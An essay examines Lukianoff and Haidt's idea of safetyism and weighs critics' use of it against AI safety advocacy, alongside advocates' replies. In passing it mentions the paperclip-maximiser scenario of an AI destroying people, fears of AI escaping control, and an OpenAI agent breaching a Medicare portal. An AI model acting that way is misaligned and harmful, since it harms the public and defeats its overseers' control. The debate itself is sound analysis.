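# Safetyism: Lukianoff and Haidt's concept and its use against AI safety advocacy

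## What Lukianoff and Haidt meant by safetyism

Safetyism is a culture or belief system that treats safety as a sacred value, one that its holders refuse to weigh against ordinary goods such as money, convenience or liberty. Greg Lukianoff, a constitutional lawyer who heads the free-speech organisation FIRE, and Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, popularised the word in their 2018 book about American childhood and campuses, *The Coddling of the American Mind*. Opponents of Covid-19 lockdowns adopted the word in 2020, and some opponents of people who warn of catastrophe from artificial intelligence began using it in 2023.

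Lukianoff and Haidt (2018) define safetyism in the book's first chapter, *The Untruth of Fragility*. They describe people who have become unwilling to make the trade-offs that "other practical and moral concerns" demand, such as accepting a few more broken arms at a school in exchange for a playground worth climbing on. Under safetyism, safety takes priority "no matter how unlikely or trivial the potential danger". Their summary at the end of the chapter is slightly narrower, since it refers to people who refuse *reasonable* trade-offs. Anyone who accuses others of safetyism therefore has to show that the trade-off they refused was reasonable.

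Haidt's example is a preschool orientation in Virginia in 2009. The school banned nuts, peanuts and anything from a factory that processes nuts. Haidt asked whether any child in the class had a nut allergy, and suggested that if none did, the school might ban only peanuts. The teacher stopped the other parents from answering, because the rules applied whether or not a child was at risk. The story is an example of safetyism because the teacher would not consider how many children were allergic when applying the rule. The ban itself may have been sensible. According to figures Lukianoff and Haidt cite, about fourteen American children in a thousand had a peanut allergy in 2008, up from four in the mid-1990s, so a school of a hundred children could expect one or two.

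Lukianoff and Haidt praise physical safety measures such as car-seat laws and childproofed homes, which helped to reduce child deaths. They object when people expand "safety" to include emotional comfort. In 2014, for example, Oberlin College urged its faculty to show concern for students' safety by using trigger warnings, which are notices that course material may upset some students. At Brown University, students tried to get the author Wendy McElroy disinvited from a debate because hearing her views could be "damaging". When that failed, they set up a room with cookies, colouring books and a video of puppies for anyone the debate distressed.

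Lukianoff restated the definition in 2020, in FIRE's *Catching up with ‘Coddling’ part two*, where he wrote that equating discomfort with danger only "generally" accompanies safetyism. The core of the idea is the refusal to make trade-offs. Someone can therefore show safetyism about a purely physical danger, which is why people could extend the word from campuses to epidemics.

### Where the word came from

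Lukianoff and Haidt (2015) first made the argument without using the word "safetyism", in *The Coddling of the American Mind*, an essay in *The Atlantic* that later gave the book its title. They wrote instead of "vindictive protectiveness", an impulse to shield students from upsetting words and to punish anyone who gets in the way, even by accident.

In 2015, Lukianoff and Haidt argued that colleges were teaching students the same distorted habits of thought that cognitive behavioural therapy teaches patients to catch. These include catastrophizing (treating an ordinary setback as a disaster) and emotional reasoning (taking a feeling as proof of a fact). One of their examples is an accounting instructor at the University of Central Florida who joked during a hard review session about being on a "killing spree". The university suspended the instructor, although nearly twenty students wrote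 to explain that it was a joke.

The word "safetyism" dates from the writing of *The Coddling*, whose acknowledgements credit Pamela Paresky, then Lukianoff's chief research officer at FIRE, with "coining the term". Lukianoff and Haidt argue in the book that adults now teach the young three "great untruths": that what doesn't kill you makes you weaker, that you should always trust your feelings, and that life is a battle between good people and evil people. They trace safetyism to the first.

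### Antifragility and the peanut trial

Lukianoff and Haidt counter that belief with an idea from Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a statistician and former trader. A china cup is fragile, while a plastic cup survives a fall but gains nothing from it. Muscles, bones and immune systems are antifragile, meaning that they grow stronger under stress and waste away without it. Lukianoff and Haidt hold that children are antifragile too. They describe a loop in which adults remove small risks, so the child gets no practice at handling them and copes worse with the next difficulty. The adults take the poor coping as a sign that the child needs more protection, so they provide more.

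Their model for this is a medical experiment, the LEAP trial of 2015. *Early Peanut Introduction for Allergy Prevention*, a 2026 review, traces the trial to a tenfold difference in peanut allergy between Jewish children in Britain and in Israel, who have similar ancestry but ate very different foods as infants. According to *Consensus communication on early peanut introduction and the prevention of peanut allergy* (Fleischer, Sicherer and colleagues, 2015), the researchers randomly assigned 640 infants at high risk of allergy, aged four to eleven months, either to eat peanut products at least three times a week or to avoid them until the age of five. At five, 17.2% of those who avoided peanut were allergic to it, compared with 3.2% of those who ate it, which means that eating peanut prevented roughly one allergy for every seven infants.

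Researchers at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reported in October 2025 that diagnosed peanut allergy had fallen from 0.79% to 0.45% of the American children in their records after doctors began to recommend feeding children peanuts early. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, but the drop is consistent with the trial's results.

The trial is a limited model for raising children, though, because it tested immune systems and can at best suggest something about character. The researchers also turned away 76 infants whose skin tests showed a strong reaction to peanut, because feeding it to them was too dangerous. Of the infants they accepted, only the eating group got peanut, in small doses that began early in life. Seven of the 319 infants in that group reacted at the first test. The trial therefore supports measured exposure to a shock that the body can survive and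 adapt to, but not to one that could kill. Lukianoff and Haidt accept this, conceding that Nietzsche's line about what doesn't kill me is false if taken literally and recommending stress only "within limits". But they go too far in saying that the allergy wave came about "precisely because" adults kept peanuts away from children. The researcher they quote said only that the old advice "may have contributed".

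### Sacred values and taboo trade-offs

"Sacred value" is also a term in psychology. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) define it as any value that a moral community treats as having "infinite or transcendental significance", so that comparing it with everyday goods is forbidden. A taboo trade-off is a proposal to make that comparison, for example by putting a price on a baby or a vote.

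People refuse such trades because even considering them is a betrayal, not because the comparison is difficult. Someone who puts a price on a friend, for example, is no longer a friend. Tetlock and colleagues write that "to compare is to destroy." In their experiments, people responded to taboo trade-offs with moral outrage and "moral cleansing", meaning acts that reaffirm one's own good standing. Their theory also predicts that the longer a decision-maker considers such a trade, the more outrage it will provoke, even if they then reject it. In a culture of safetyism, then, merely asking about a precaution's downsides should provoke anger, which fits the preschool teacher's annoyance at Haidt's question.

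Tetlock and colleagues list racial equality, faith in God and the radical libertarian's commitment to individual autonomy as sacred values, so an opponent of safetyism may be guarding one too. They also warn that a community's choices can differ from what it declares. *Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred Values* (2017) adds that most experiments involve low stakes, and that as the stakes rise people have to start making trade-offs, because nobody has unlimited resources for every sacred value. A slogan such as "no price is too high for safety" is therefore weak evidence of safetyism, and how people act is better evidence.

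Some people who invoke safety may not hold it as a sacred value. The 2015 essay mentions a New Jersey college that suspended a professor over a photograph of his daughter in a *Game of Thrones* T-shirt, two months after he had filed a grievance against the college. Lukianoff and Haidt suspected "cynical ends" behind some such cases.

### The evidence and the critics

The book's claims about student thinking rested largely on anecdotes. *Cognitive distortions linked to safetyism beliefs, support for trigger warnings* (Sanchez, 2022) describes a first empirical test of them by Jared Celniker, Peter Ditto and two colleagues. The researchers surveyed 786 people from the University of California, Irvine's participant pool online, for course credit. Participants rated how often they engaged in ten cognitive distortions and how far they agreed with "safetyism-inspired beliefs", such as that speech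 can be violence or that emotional pain is dangerous. One survey item, which appears in P2P Foundation's *Trigger Warnings*, was that a speaker's intentions don't matter compared with the listener's feelings.

Students who reported more distorted thinking endorsed these beliefs more strongly, even after the researchers controlled for resilience, analytic thinking and other traits. Stronger safetyism-inspired beliefs were also associated with lower resilience, weaker analytic thinking, more avoidance of conflict and more liberal politics. Celniker and colleagues stress that a correlation cannot show the direction of influence, that distorted thinking may go with extreme beliefs of any kind, and that they created the safetyism scale just for this study. The sample beliefs also all concern speech and feelings. The study therefore tests the emotional beliefs that accompany safetyism, but not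 its core, which is the refusal of trade-offs and disregard for low probabilities.

In the fall of 2024, Pratt, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 738 American undergraduates to watch videos of an instructor giving a short lecture on trauma, with different notices beforehand. In *Sending Signals*, they report that students who heard that the classroom was a safe space felt safer and became more willing to discuss controversial topics, although they also thought the instructor was more supportive of censorship. A reader of the book would expect the link to censorship, but would hardly expect students to become more willing to talk.

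Critics of the original essay mostly objected to its attack on trigger warnings. Lukianoff replied in 2020 that at least five studies had since appeared and that the warnings gave no benefit; the one study of people with post-traumatic stress disorder suggested that they might raise anxiety. He also rejected the word "snowflake", which Haidt dislikes too. The book had blamed rising depression among teenagers partly on overprotection and partly on smartphones and social media, but other researchers soon reported that screen time as such had only a trivial link to mental health. Lukianoff agreed that the evidence on screen time was weak but defended a narrower claim about girls and social media, citing ten experiments, seven of which found that cutting back improved well-being. That claim may be right, but it doesn't show that overprotection harms children, which is the part of the theory that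 the concept of safetyism depends on.

Lukianoff and Haidt anticipated the objection that the word "safetyism" insults people with real troubles. In a passage quoted in Heterodox Academy's review, they grant that most young people "don't have easy, pampered childhoods". Another worry is that people use the charge as a partisan weapon. A commentator in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) wrote that accusers "tend to point the finger at the concerns of those we disagree with", and called school curricula that gloss over slavery safetyist as well.

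Paresky, who coined the word, had a similar concern during the lockdowns. In *Safetyism Isn’t the Problem*, Paresky pointed out that everyone tolerates some risk, and that people who listen only to their opponents' most extreme voices will see safetyism on one side and a reckless "anti-safetyism" on the other. Paresky still thought the charge fitted some conduct, such as officials closing beaches and ordering masks outdoors even as evidence mounted that the virus seldom spread in the open air.

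### Caution, precaution and concept creep

People who are cautious in the ordinary sense consider how large and how likely a danger is, and give up only as much for protection as it is worth. They can strongly favor safety and still weigh it against other things they value.

The precautionary principle is harder to distinguish from safetyism. It is a family of rules that restrict an activity suspected of serious harm before anyone has proved the harm. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against possible serious or irreversible damage. The cost-effectiveness condition allows trade-offs. Stronger versions place the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead, and some do not consider cost. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that a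 rule of that kind would forbid its own restrictions, since restrictions carry risks too. A strong version that covers even slight harms comes close to safetyism, but the motive differs, because precaution responds to uncertainty about a danger and should relax as knowledge improves.

Doctors were wrong to tell parents to keep peanuts away from infants, and the advice did harm, but their reversal shows how a mistaken precaution differs from a sacred value. People do not usually give up a sacred value because of a clinical trial. Within about six months of the LEAP results, however, ten medical organisations had jointly endorsed early peanut feeding for high-risk infants.

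Concept creep is the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for a change in what words mean. He found that since the 1980s psychologists had extended terms such as abuse, bullying and trauma to milder cases and to new kinds of case. Haslam told The Christian Science Monitor (*How safety first ethos is destabilizing US society*, 2019) that trauma once meant experiences like torture, combat or sexual assault, but that people now apply the word to a divorce or the loss of a business. Concept creep widens what counts as harm, while safetyism gives the prevention of harm absolute priority. They reinforce each other, but either can occur alone.

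These distinctions yield four questions to put to any position that someone calls safetyist.

1. Does it refuse trade-offs? The definition rests on this. Look for a cost that would change its holders' minds, or a condition under which they would accept the risk. If they can name one, the charge fails in its strict sense, however high they set the bar.
2. Does it ignore probability? Holders who would demand the same measures at one chance in ten and at one in a billion are not weighing the danger. Disagreement over what the probability is does not count.
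3. Does it stretch the meaning of safety, so that offence or discomfort borrows the urgency of physical injury?
4. Does it weaken those it protects? This is a claim about cause and effect, and it needs evidence that the people or systems in question gain strength from the shocks they would otherwise meet, and that they would survive them.

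## The charge that AI safety advocacy is safetyism

In April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the online magazine Pirate Wires published *Against Safetyism*, an essay by Byrne Hobart, who writes a finance newsletter, and Tobias Huber, a writer and technology founder. Hobart and Huber (2023) were early in using the word against AI safety advocacy, meaning public argument for measures against catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Others have since made much the same case, with or without the word. Few of them include every step, but together they argue as follows.

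1. The catastrophes that advocates fear are speculative.
2. Advocates let these fears override every other good.
3. Delaying AI has large costs in lives and economic growth, which advocates leave uncounted.
4. Restricting AI creates dangers of its own, such as concentrated power.
5. AI safety advocacy is therefore a serious danger itself.

The second step makes this a charge of safetyism. Without it, the argument is an ordinary complaint that a policy's drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

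### How speculative the harms are

In the opening paragraphs, as excerpted in RealClearBooks' *Against Safetyism*, Hobart and Huber describe two thought experiments: "Roko's basilisk", a future AI that punishes people who did not help to create it, and the "paperclip maximiser", an AI built to make paperclips that turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips. They object that such scenarios rest on "questionable" and often anthropomorphic assumptions, such as that designers can't build safety measures into AI, that nobody can contain it, that natural selection will shape it, or that a superintelligent AI "will invariably turn evil".

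Few people could defend those assumptions as certainties, but the case for worry requires only that safety measures might fail. The paperclip maximiser thought experiment was meant to show that an AI could kill people because it is indifferent to them, without being evil.

Matthew Petti made a more careful version of the objection in September 2026 in Reason, a libertarian magazine. He asks whether AI could outdo people at all kinds of tasks, whether AI that builds better AI would set off an "intelligence explosion", whether something can become smarter than humans while staying fixed on arbitrary, destructive goals, and whether being smarter would be enough to overcome human will and social and economic forces. The scenarios he has in mind require the answer to all four questions to be yes, which makes them less likely than any single yes, but not negligibly unlikely. If each yes had a 60%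 chance, independently of the others, the chance of all four would be about 13%. Petti reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at 10%.

The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts the idea of superintelligence itself. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) calls most "doomer" scenarios "preposterous", beginning with the paperclip maximiser. He argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. This is a good reason to distrust stories in which an AI becomes omniscient just by thinking, but AI's progress has undermined it as a reason to expect AI to stay below a dangerous level. Pinker said in 2023 that he doubted AI would improve exponentially. In his reply,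 *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) points out that models have gone from failing at "two trophies plus one" to solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow.

### Whether advocates let fear override everything else

Hobart and Huber returned to the subject in their 2024 book, *Boom: Bubbles and the End of Stagnation*. In a passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day…*, they write of "an obsession with existential risks" and claim that "AI safetyism" has become dominant in Silicon Valley. To support the charge of obsession, which is a claim about people's state of mind, they would need to show people turning down reasonable trade-offs.

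Mike Solana, who runs Pirate Wires, introduced Hobart and Huber's text with an editorial note that differs from it in tone. He calls concern about AI "justified" in general and says he is not "a blind accelerationist", but he describes AI safety people as "a little bit out of control" and suggests that safetyism is "perhaps" more dangerous than any of the field's existential concerns. He also writes that firebombing data centres is not a reasonable alternative to progress. He was probably thinking of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who had argued in *Time* a few weeks earlier that governments enforcing a worldwide ban should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

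Yudkowsky's proposal is probably the best single piece of evidence that some advocates put AI safety above everything else. But the proposal, however alarming, was a trade-off between two disasters. He believed that superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, so he chose the disaster he thought was smaller.

James Pethokoukis, who writes a pro-growth newsletter, found similar absolutism behind softer language. In *The economics of AI apocalypse*, he warns that some people who talk calmly of pauses and guardrails would really like to end AI development: "Full stop. Shut it down. Move on." He may be right about what they want. But he drew this lesson from an economics paper that models the trade-off between existential risk and growth, which someone who held safety as a sacred value would refuse to consider.

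### The cost of delay

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, writes in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023 that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He calls the deaths that a blocked AI would have prevented "a form of murder". He expects AI to help with disease, car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, but doesn't estimate how many people it would save. The manifesto does not contain the word "safetyism". Andreessen names the precautionary principle as the enemy and calls it "deeply immoral", and he lists "existential risk" among the slogans of what he describes as a long campaign against technology.

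Andreessen's argument about delay depends on a judgement about the danger of AI, which can't be made just by pointing to the lives at stake. About 62 million people die each year. For a rough calculation, suppose, generously, that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths as soon as it arrived. A one-year pause would then lead to about six million additional deaths. But a little over eight billion people are alive, so a pause that lowered the chance of extinction by about one in 1,300 would save as many lives on average. Andreessen can hold that the pause would do less than that, because the danger is tiny or because a pause would not reduce it.

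The calculation also leaves out everyone not yet born. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the speaker argues that extinction differs from even a very large economic shock because it loses "the entire future stream of welfare", and that this changes how economists should treat small probabilities. Andreessen's side can fairly reply that anyone who gives the far future enough weight can make even a tiny risk outweigh any present good, which in practice comes close to treating safety as sacred.

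Critics who dismiss AI's harms as speculative but count its potential cures as benefits face a further difficulty, because both depend on forecasts about systems that do not yet exist. An AI capable enough to end most disease would also be capable enough to be dangerous if someone misused it or if no one could control it.

Guillaume Verdon reaches Andreessen's conclusion through an argument from thermodynamics. Verdon, a physicist who once worked at Google, co-founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible and opposes restraints on it. He posted as "Beff Jezos" until *Forbes* identified him in December 2023, and Andreessen lists that pseudonym among the "patron saints" of his manifesto. Verdon and his co-founders argue that physics favours systems that capture and use more and more energy, and that people should help intelligent civilisation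 grow because it is the best such system so far. They usually call their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists, rather than "safetyists". The argument is weak because what physics favours does not show what is good for people. It also makes any harm from delay nearly irrelevant, since on this view acceleration would be right whether or not it saved lives.

### The nuclear comparison

Hobart and Huber use historical examples to argue that caution can do more harm than the thing it guards against. In *Boom* they list what they call "pseudo-environmental" policies against nuclear energy, the backlash against fracking, and complaints that space exploration takes money from problems on Earth. Nuclear power is the best test case of the three, because researchers have measured the dangers of both the technology and what people used instead.

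*The Coward's Epistemology* (Capitalism Magazine, 2026) claims that coal plants killed more people every year than nuclear power has in its history, while regulators obstructed only nuclear. Good evidence supports the first half of this claim. *Mortality risk from United States coal electricity generation* (Henneman et al., 2023) attributes about 460,000 deaths among older Americans between 1999 and 2020 to particles from coal plants, including roughly 43,000 a year early in that period. For Chernobyl, by far the worst reactor accident, a group led by United Nations agencies estimated in 2005 that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people would eventually die from radiation exposure.

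Germany's nuclear phase-out is an example of the harm a restriction can do. The country closed its last three reactors on 15 April 2023, two days before *Against Safetyism* appeared. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) compared the power system after the first closures in 2011 with a model of how it would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal replaced most of the lost output, and estimated the cost at about $12 billion a year, mostly from some 1,100 additional deaths a year due to air pollution.

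Hobart and Huber have a real example of caution doing harm, though a smaller one than critics often suggest. Fear of radiation explains only some of the shortfall in reactors. American utilities cancelled reactors in the 1970s and 1980s partly because construction ran far over budget and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. Regulators did eventually restrict coal, and Henneman and colleagues found that American deaths from coal particles had fallen to about 1,600 a year by 2020, as owners fitted pollution controls and closed plants. The coal rules saved lives because they matched the danger, unlike the restrictions on nuclear power, which led to deaths.

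The comparison between nuclear power and AI holds in one important respect. Rules made in fear can last for decades after better evidence arrives, so someone who proposes a pause should say what would end it. The comparison is much weaker in other respects. By the time Germany closed its reactors, engineers had more than fifty years of operating records, including those of bad accidents, and a reactor accident has a limited reach. No comparable record exists for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks, and if it caused human extinction, nobody would be left to correct the mistake. Germany also knew which fuels it would burn instead, whereas no one knows how many people would die because AI was delayed.

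Nuclear physics produced weapons as well as power stations. Governments have restricted the spread of those weapons by treaty since 1970, and hardly anyone calls that safetyism. Hobart and Huber's analogy works if AI resembles nuclear power, but the people they criticise think it resembles nuclear weapons. The history of reactors can't show which comparison is right.

### Concentrated power and other new dangers

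Petti argues in Reason that would-be regulators, including the leaders of AI companies, are pushing to keep the technology "in the hands of an unaccountable monopoly". He adds that a ban on uncontrolled research would leave the public with less understanding of AI and without the tools to defend itself against harmful uses. As evidence he cites *AI 2027*, a pair of scenarios from the AI Futures Project. In the happier one, the US government puts all AI laboratories under presidential control, and a benevolent AI ends up running a world government. Petti finds this dystopian, as many readers would. But the scenarios are forecasts, so they don't show that the project is advocating this outcome.

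In *Who Owns the Machines?*, the software engineer Ian Duncan (2026) similarly worries less about a rogue superintelligence than about attackers who use inexpensive AI to break into fragile infrastructure, and about a few firms that exploit public alarm to keep the technology for themselves.

This objection applies to some proposals more than others. A licence with high fixed costs favours big companies, which can afford the lawyers. A pause on the most capable systems restricts the leading companies first and gives smaller rivals time to catch up. Power could also concentrate without any safety rules, since few companies can pay for the largest training runs. Petti and Duncan have a good case against licensing and nationalisation, but a weaker one against safety measures in general.

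Zack Korman (2026) argues in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* that the laboratories' fixation on a coming "machine god" distracts from mundane dangers and makes them worse. His example is an OpenAI agent that breached a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. He thinks safety work is aimed at the wrong target, so he wants more caution about dangers like this breach, which is hardly a speculative harm.

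Hobart and Huber draw the boldest conclusion. In a passage reprinted by Cafe Hayek, they write that the obsession with aligning AI with human values could, by holding back progress, "become an existential risk in itself". Taken literally, this means a risk of extinction or some equally permanent loss. A permanent ban might qualify if humanity turned out to need advanced AI to survive some other catastrophe, or if stagnation became impossible to escape. A pause that ended after two years, or once developers had met a stated condition, would not qualify. It could still be a harmful mistake, but that is a more modest charge and easier to defend.

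### What the critics of 2026 concede

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee who feared that the company's product could destroy humanity, resigned in September 2026, setting off weeks of public argument. Several well-known critics joined in, and they conceded more about AI risk than readers would guess from their headlines.

Michael Lind makes the most sweeping comparison in the headline of his article, *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026). He argues that existing laws, "with modifications", can deal with "any threats" from AI, and notes that President Trump and Lina Khan, former head of the Federal Trade Commission, had reached this view from opposite directions. Lind thus grants that AI poses threats and that the law needs some changes. He also rejects self-regulation by the industry, arguing that it has mostly worked where the potential harm to the public is minor, as with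 video games, and he evidently doesn't consider the potential harm from AI minor.

Covid is an odd comparison for an unfounded fear, because any panic was about a real disease. The World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The comparison can only show that a response may be hasty or excessive. Lind's remedy also has a gap. Khan notes that prosecutors can already charge companies and their chief executives for releasing dangerous products. That may deter ordinary harms, but nobody can prosecute after an extinction, and a company that doubts the danger will not fear the penalty.

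Petti grants that AI has harmful uses, but he disputes the danger from superintelligence and the wisdom of the proposed remedies. He complains that some design choices inspired by fear of superintelligence "make AI harder to control", an objection that assumes control matters.

Pinker concedes the most. The subheading of his first essay reads "The dangers of AI are real, but doomerism may be counterproductive". His second essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), includes a line promising to explain "the difference between AI safety and AI doom". In it he attacks the extinction ending of *AI 2027* and Alexander's estimate that AI has between a one-in-five and a one-in-three chance of wiping out humanity. According to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire written in Rand's voice, Pinker dismisses such figures as "moods with decimal points"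 but agrees with Alexander that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it. If that summary is fair, Pinker accuses one group of advocates of bad forecasting but does not oppose most safety rules.

### Two claims in one word

The charge of safetyism combines a psychological claim, that advocates cannot weigh trade-offs, with a policy claim, that the downsides of their proposals are too great. Either claim can be true without the other. Someone too frightened to consider any downside might still support a cheap and sensible testing rule, and an economist who weighs every downside carefully might get one estimate badly wrong and recommend a ruinous ban.

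The two claims also need different evidence. Testing the first means asking advocates what would change their minds, while testing the second means estimating what a particular proposal would cost and prevent. Hobart and Huber's charge of "obsession" is a claim of the first kind, as is Petti's description of an "almost religious belief" in superintelligence. Petti traces that belief partly to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and calculation how to do the most good. Its members may calculate badly, but people who put a price on saving a life are unlikely to treat trade-offs as taboo. Andreessen and Lind argue mainly about policy, which is more useful to a legislator because a law's effects don't depend on its supporters' feelings.

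Most of the ill will comes from explanations of why people fear AI. Alexander accused Pinker of spreading claims that people fear AI because they are male or live unconventionally. Pinker replied that he had not called Alexander names and that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

### Who pays for the backlash

Some defenders of AI safety question the critics' motives in turn. Tyler Johnston (2026), who founded the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, alleges in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that the AI industry and its political allies pushed much of the criticism that followed Coxon's resignation. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", and found that each became much more common right after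 the resignation. The accounts he names include those of the White House, the advocacy groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, and Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of the political advocacy.

Johnston's evidence that critics have ties to the industry is stronger than his evidence that they coordinated. He looked for accounts that were promoting the criticism, so it is unsurprising that the ones he found were promoting it. One would also expect a sudden rise in criticism after a resignation thread with 173 million views, even if nobody had organised it. Johnston grants that safety groups are also well funded, and that some of the most active critics have no known ties to the industry.

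In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls extinction a story imposed by the AI industry. Alexander (2026) responds in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* by citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The survey is good evidence that the fear did not start as marketing, although it can't show that the researchers are right.

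Neither accusation settles whether the argument is sound. Closing Germany's reactors led to deaths even though Andreessen has money in AI companies, and Anthropic's systems might be dangerous even though the company might profit from strict licensing. Financial interests matter most where readers have to take someone's word, for instance on a cost estimate built from private data or a company's account of its own safety tests. Duncan is right that "A reference check is not an ad hominem", but someone still has to verify the figures that such a check flags.

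## Whether the charge fits: the replies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale dangers from technology, published its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public firmly supports it. More than 71,000 people have signed the statement.

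### What advocates would trade

The two conditions answer the charge of holding safety sacred only if they allow a trade-off, meaning that the people who set them would accept some remaining danger for the sake of another good. A preschool that bans nuts could promise to allow them once everyone agrees that nuts are safe, and still refuse any trade-off. The Statement doesn't say whether "safely" leaves room for some danger.

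The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, writes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that before anyone builds superintelligence, the risk of everyone dying must become "very low. Not zero, but far lower than it is now". He doubts that anyone can prove a superintelligence safe, and wants developers to bring the risk down to an acceptable level because "there are big costs to not building it". He accepts a trade-off, so the charge of safetyism in its strict sense fails against him. But he gives no number, so someone who would accept one chance in a thousand and someone who insists on one in a billion could both agree with him.

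Critics reply that nobody could meet the conditions. One of Mowshowitz's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever won both scientific consensus and public approval in advance. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, said he would have kept quiet about a call never to build superintelligence. The "until proven safe" clause bothered him because he couldn't see how existing research could continue under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, who assumed the drafters had meant the clause as a concession to people like Ball. Ball's worry is reasonable, because the Statement does not say who would judge the consensus or what experiments they could use to reach it.

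Ball also argued that only a global body with enormous power could enforce the ban. Defenders answered that countries already ban unsafe products without such a body, and that campaigners against child labour didn't first have to define "child" or "labour". The analogy is a fair defence of stating a goal before a method, but it doesn't show that the method will be easy to carry out. One country's secret AI project could also affect the rest of the world far more than one country's factories.

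The ban is narrower than many of its critics assume. The note above the Statement acknowledges that AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity", and *Keep The Future Human*, which argues for blocking superintelligence, lists powerful systems that companies should keep building, including narrow systems, "oracles" that only answer questions, and general systems no more capable than people. Mowshowitz adds that the Statement's loudest opponents don't expect superintelligence for years, so by their own forecasts the ban would hardly affect them in the meantime. That was a good debating point in 2025, but it gets weaker as AI improves, because the closer superintelligence is, the sooner people would otherwise get the benefits that the ban holds back.

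### Optimists about everything else

Many AI safety advocates want other technologies to advance faster. Clara Collier, who edits the magazine *Asterisk*, argues that this is true of effective altruists in *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!*, an exchange of letters with Jason Crawford, the founder of the Roots of Progress. Crawford's organisation is part of the progress studies movement, which studies what causes scientific, technological and economic progress and how to speed it up. Collier writes that her fellow effective altruists worry, but mostly about AI and gene synthesis, and calls many of them "temporarily embarrassed techno-optimists". She points out that some of the best defences against those two dangers are themselves new technologies, such as germicidal ultraviolet light and better computer security. Open Philanthropy, then effective altruism's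 largest funder, also paid for work on how to make science and innovation more productive.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, describes the same people in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025). She says the image of "safetyists" who want to remove every risk, "cost-benefit be damned", doesn't fit a community so fond of expected values and long-shot bets with huge payoffs. Collier and Toner both know and like the people they describe, but readers can check their accounts against the grants and spreadsheets, which are public.

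This evidence rebuts the claim that advocates are timid by temperament or belong to a general culture of safetyism. It can't show that they weigh AI fairly, because a person may treat safety as sacred on one subject and accept trade-offs on all others. Someone who weighs every danger carefully would also be relaxed about most of them and alarmed by one, if that one really were much larger. Telling the two apart requires asking what they would accept within AI itself, so Mowshowitz's "not zero" is better evidence than enthusiasm for nuclear power.

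Crawford replies to Collier that good intentions may not matter. He writes that if effective altruists support rules that halt progress, they risk becoming "in practice and in effect, neo-Luddites", whatever they feel. He thus drops the charge about their psychology but still objects to the policies they support.

### What follows from not knowing

Tyler Cowen, an economist who helped start progress studies, argued in 2023 that nobody can foresee where AI will lead, just as no one knew at first what the printing press would change. He called existential risk from AI "a distant possibility, just like every other future", and concluded that "We should take the plunge."

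In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander called this the "safe uncertainty fallacy", the inference that things will be fine because nobody has any idea what will happen. He gave the example of astronomers seeing an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Nobody would know what would happen, and few people would find that reassuring. He then tried three ways of repairing Cowen's argument.

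- *Inventions almost never wipe out humanity, so the starting estimate should be near zero.* Alexander replies that one could equally count the times a cleverer human species replaced its predecessor, and start near 100%. His prehistory is rough, but he is right that someone must first argue for one comparison over the other.
- *Extinction is one of a hundred possible outcomes, so its chance is about 1%.* This fails because anyone can change the answer by splitting the outcomes more finely.
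- *Nobody has proved the danger, so it counts as zero.* Alexander recalls doctors in early 2020 who said there was "no evidence" that the new coronavirus spread between people, when nobody had yet looked.

Alexander's own rule, that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it 50%, has the same defect as counting outcomes. At most one of "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change little" can be true, so they can't each have a 50% chance. His figure of 33% for extinction therefore rests on his judgement of the arguments, not on uncertainty.

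He also left Cowen's best point unanswered. Cowen noted that destruction is easy to describe ("boom!"), while a future in which everything holds together takes far more explaining, so people who discuss AI at length may talk themselves into gloom. If that bias is real, it is a reason to lower one's estimate of the risk somewhat, but not to zero. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen’s Existential Risk* observed that radical uncertainty about AI's safety would make pessimists more hopeful and optimists less so.

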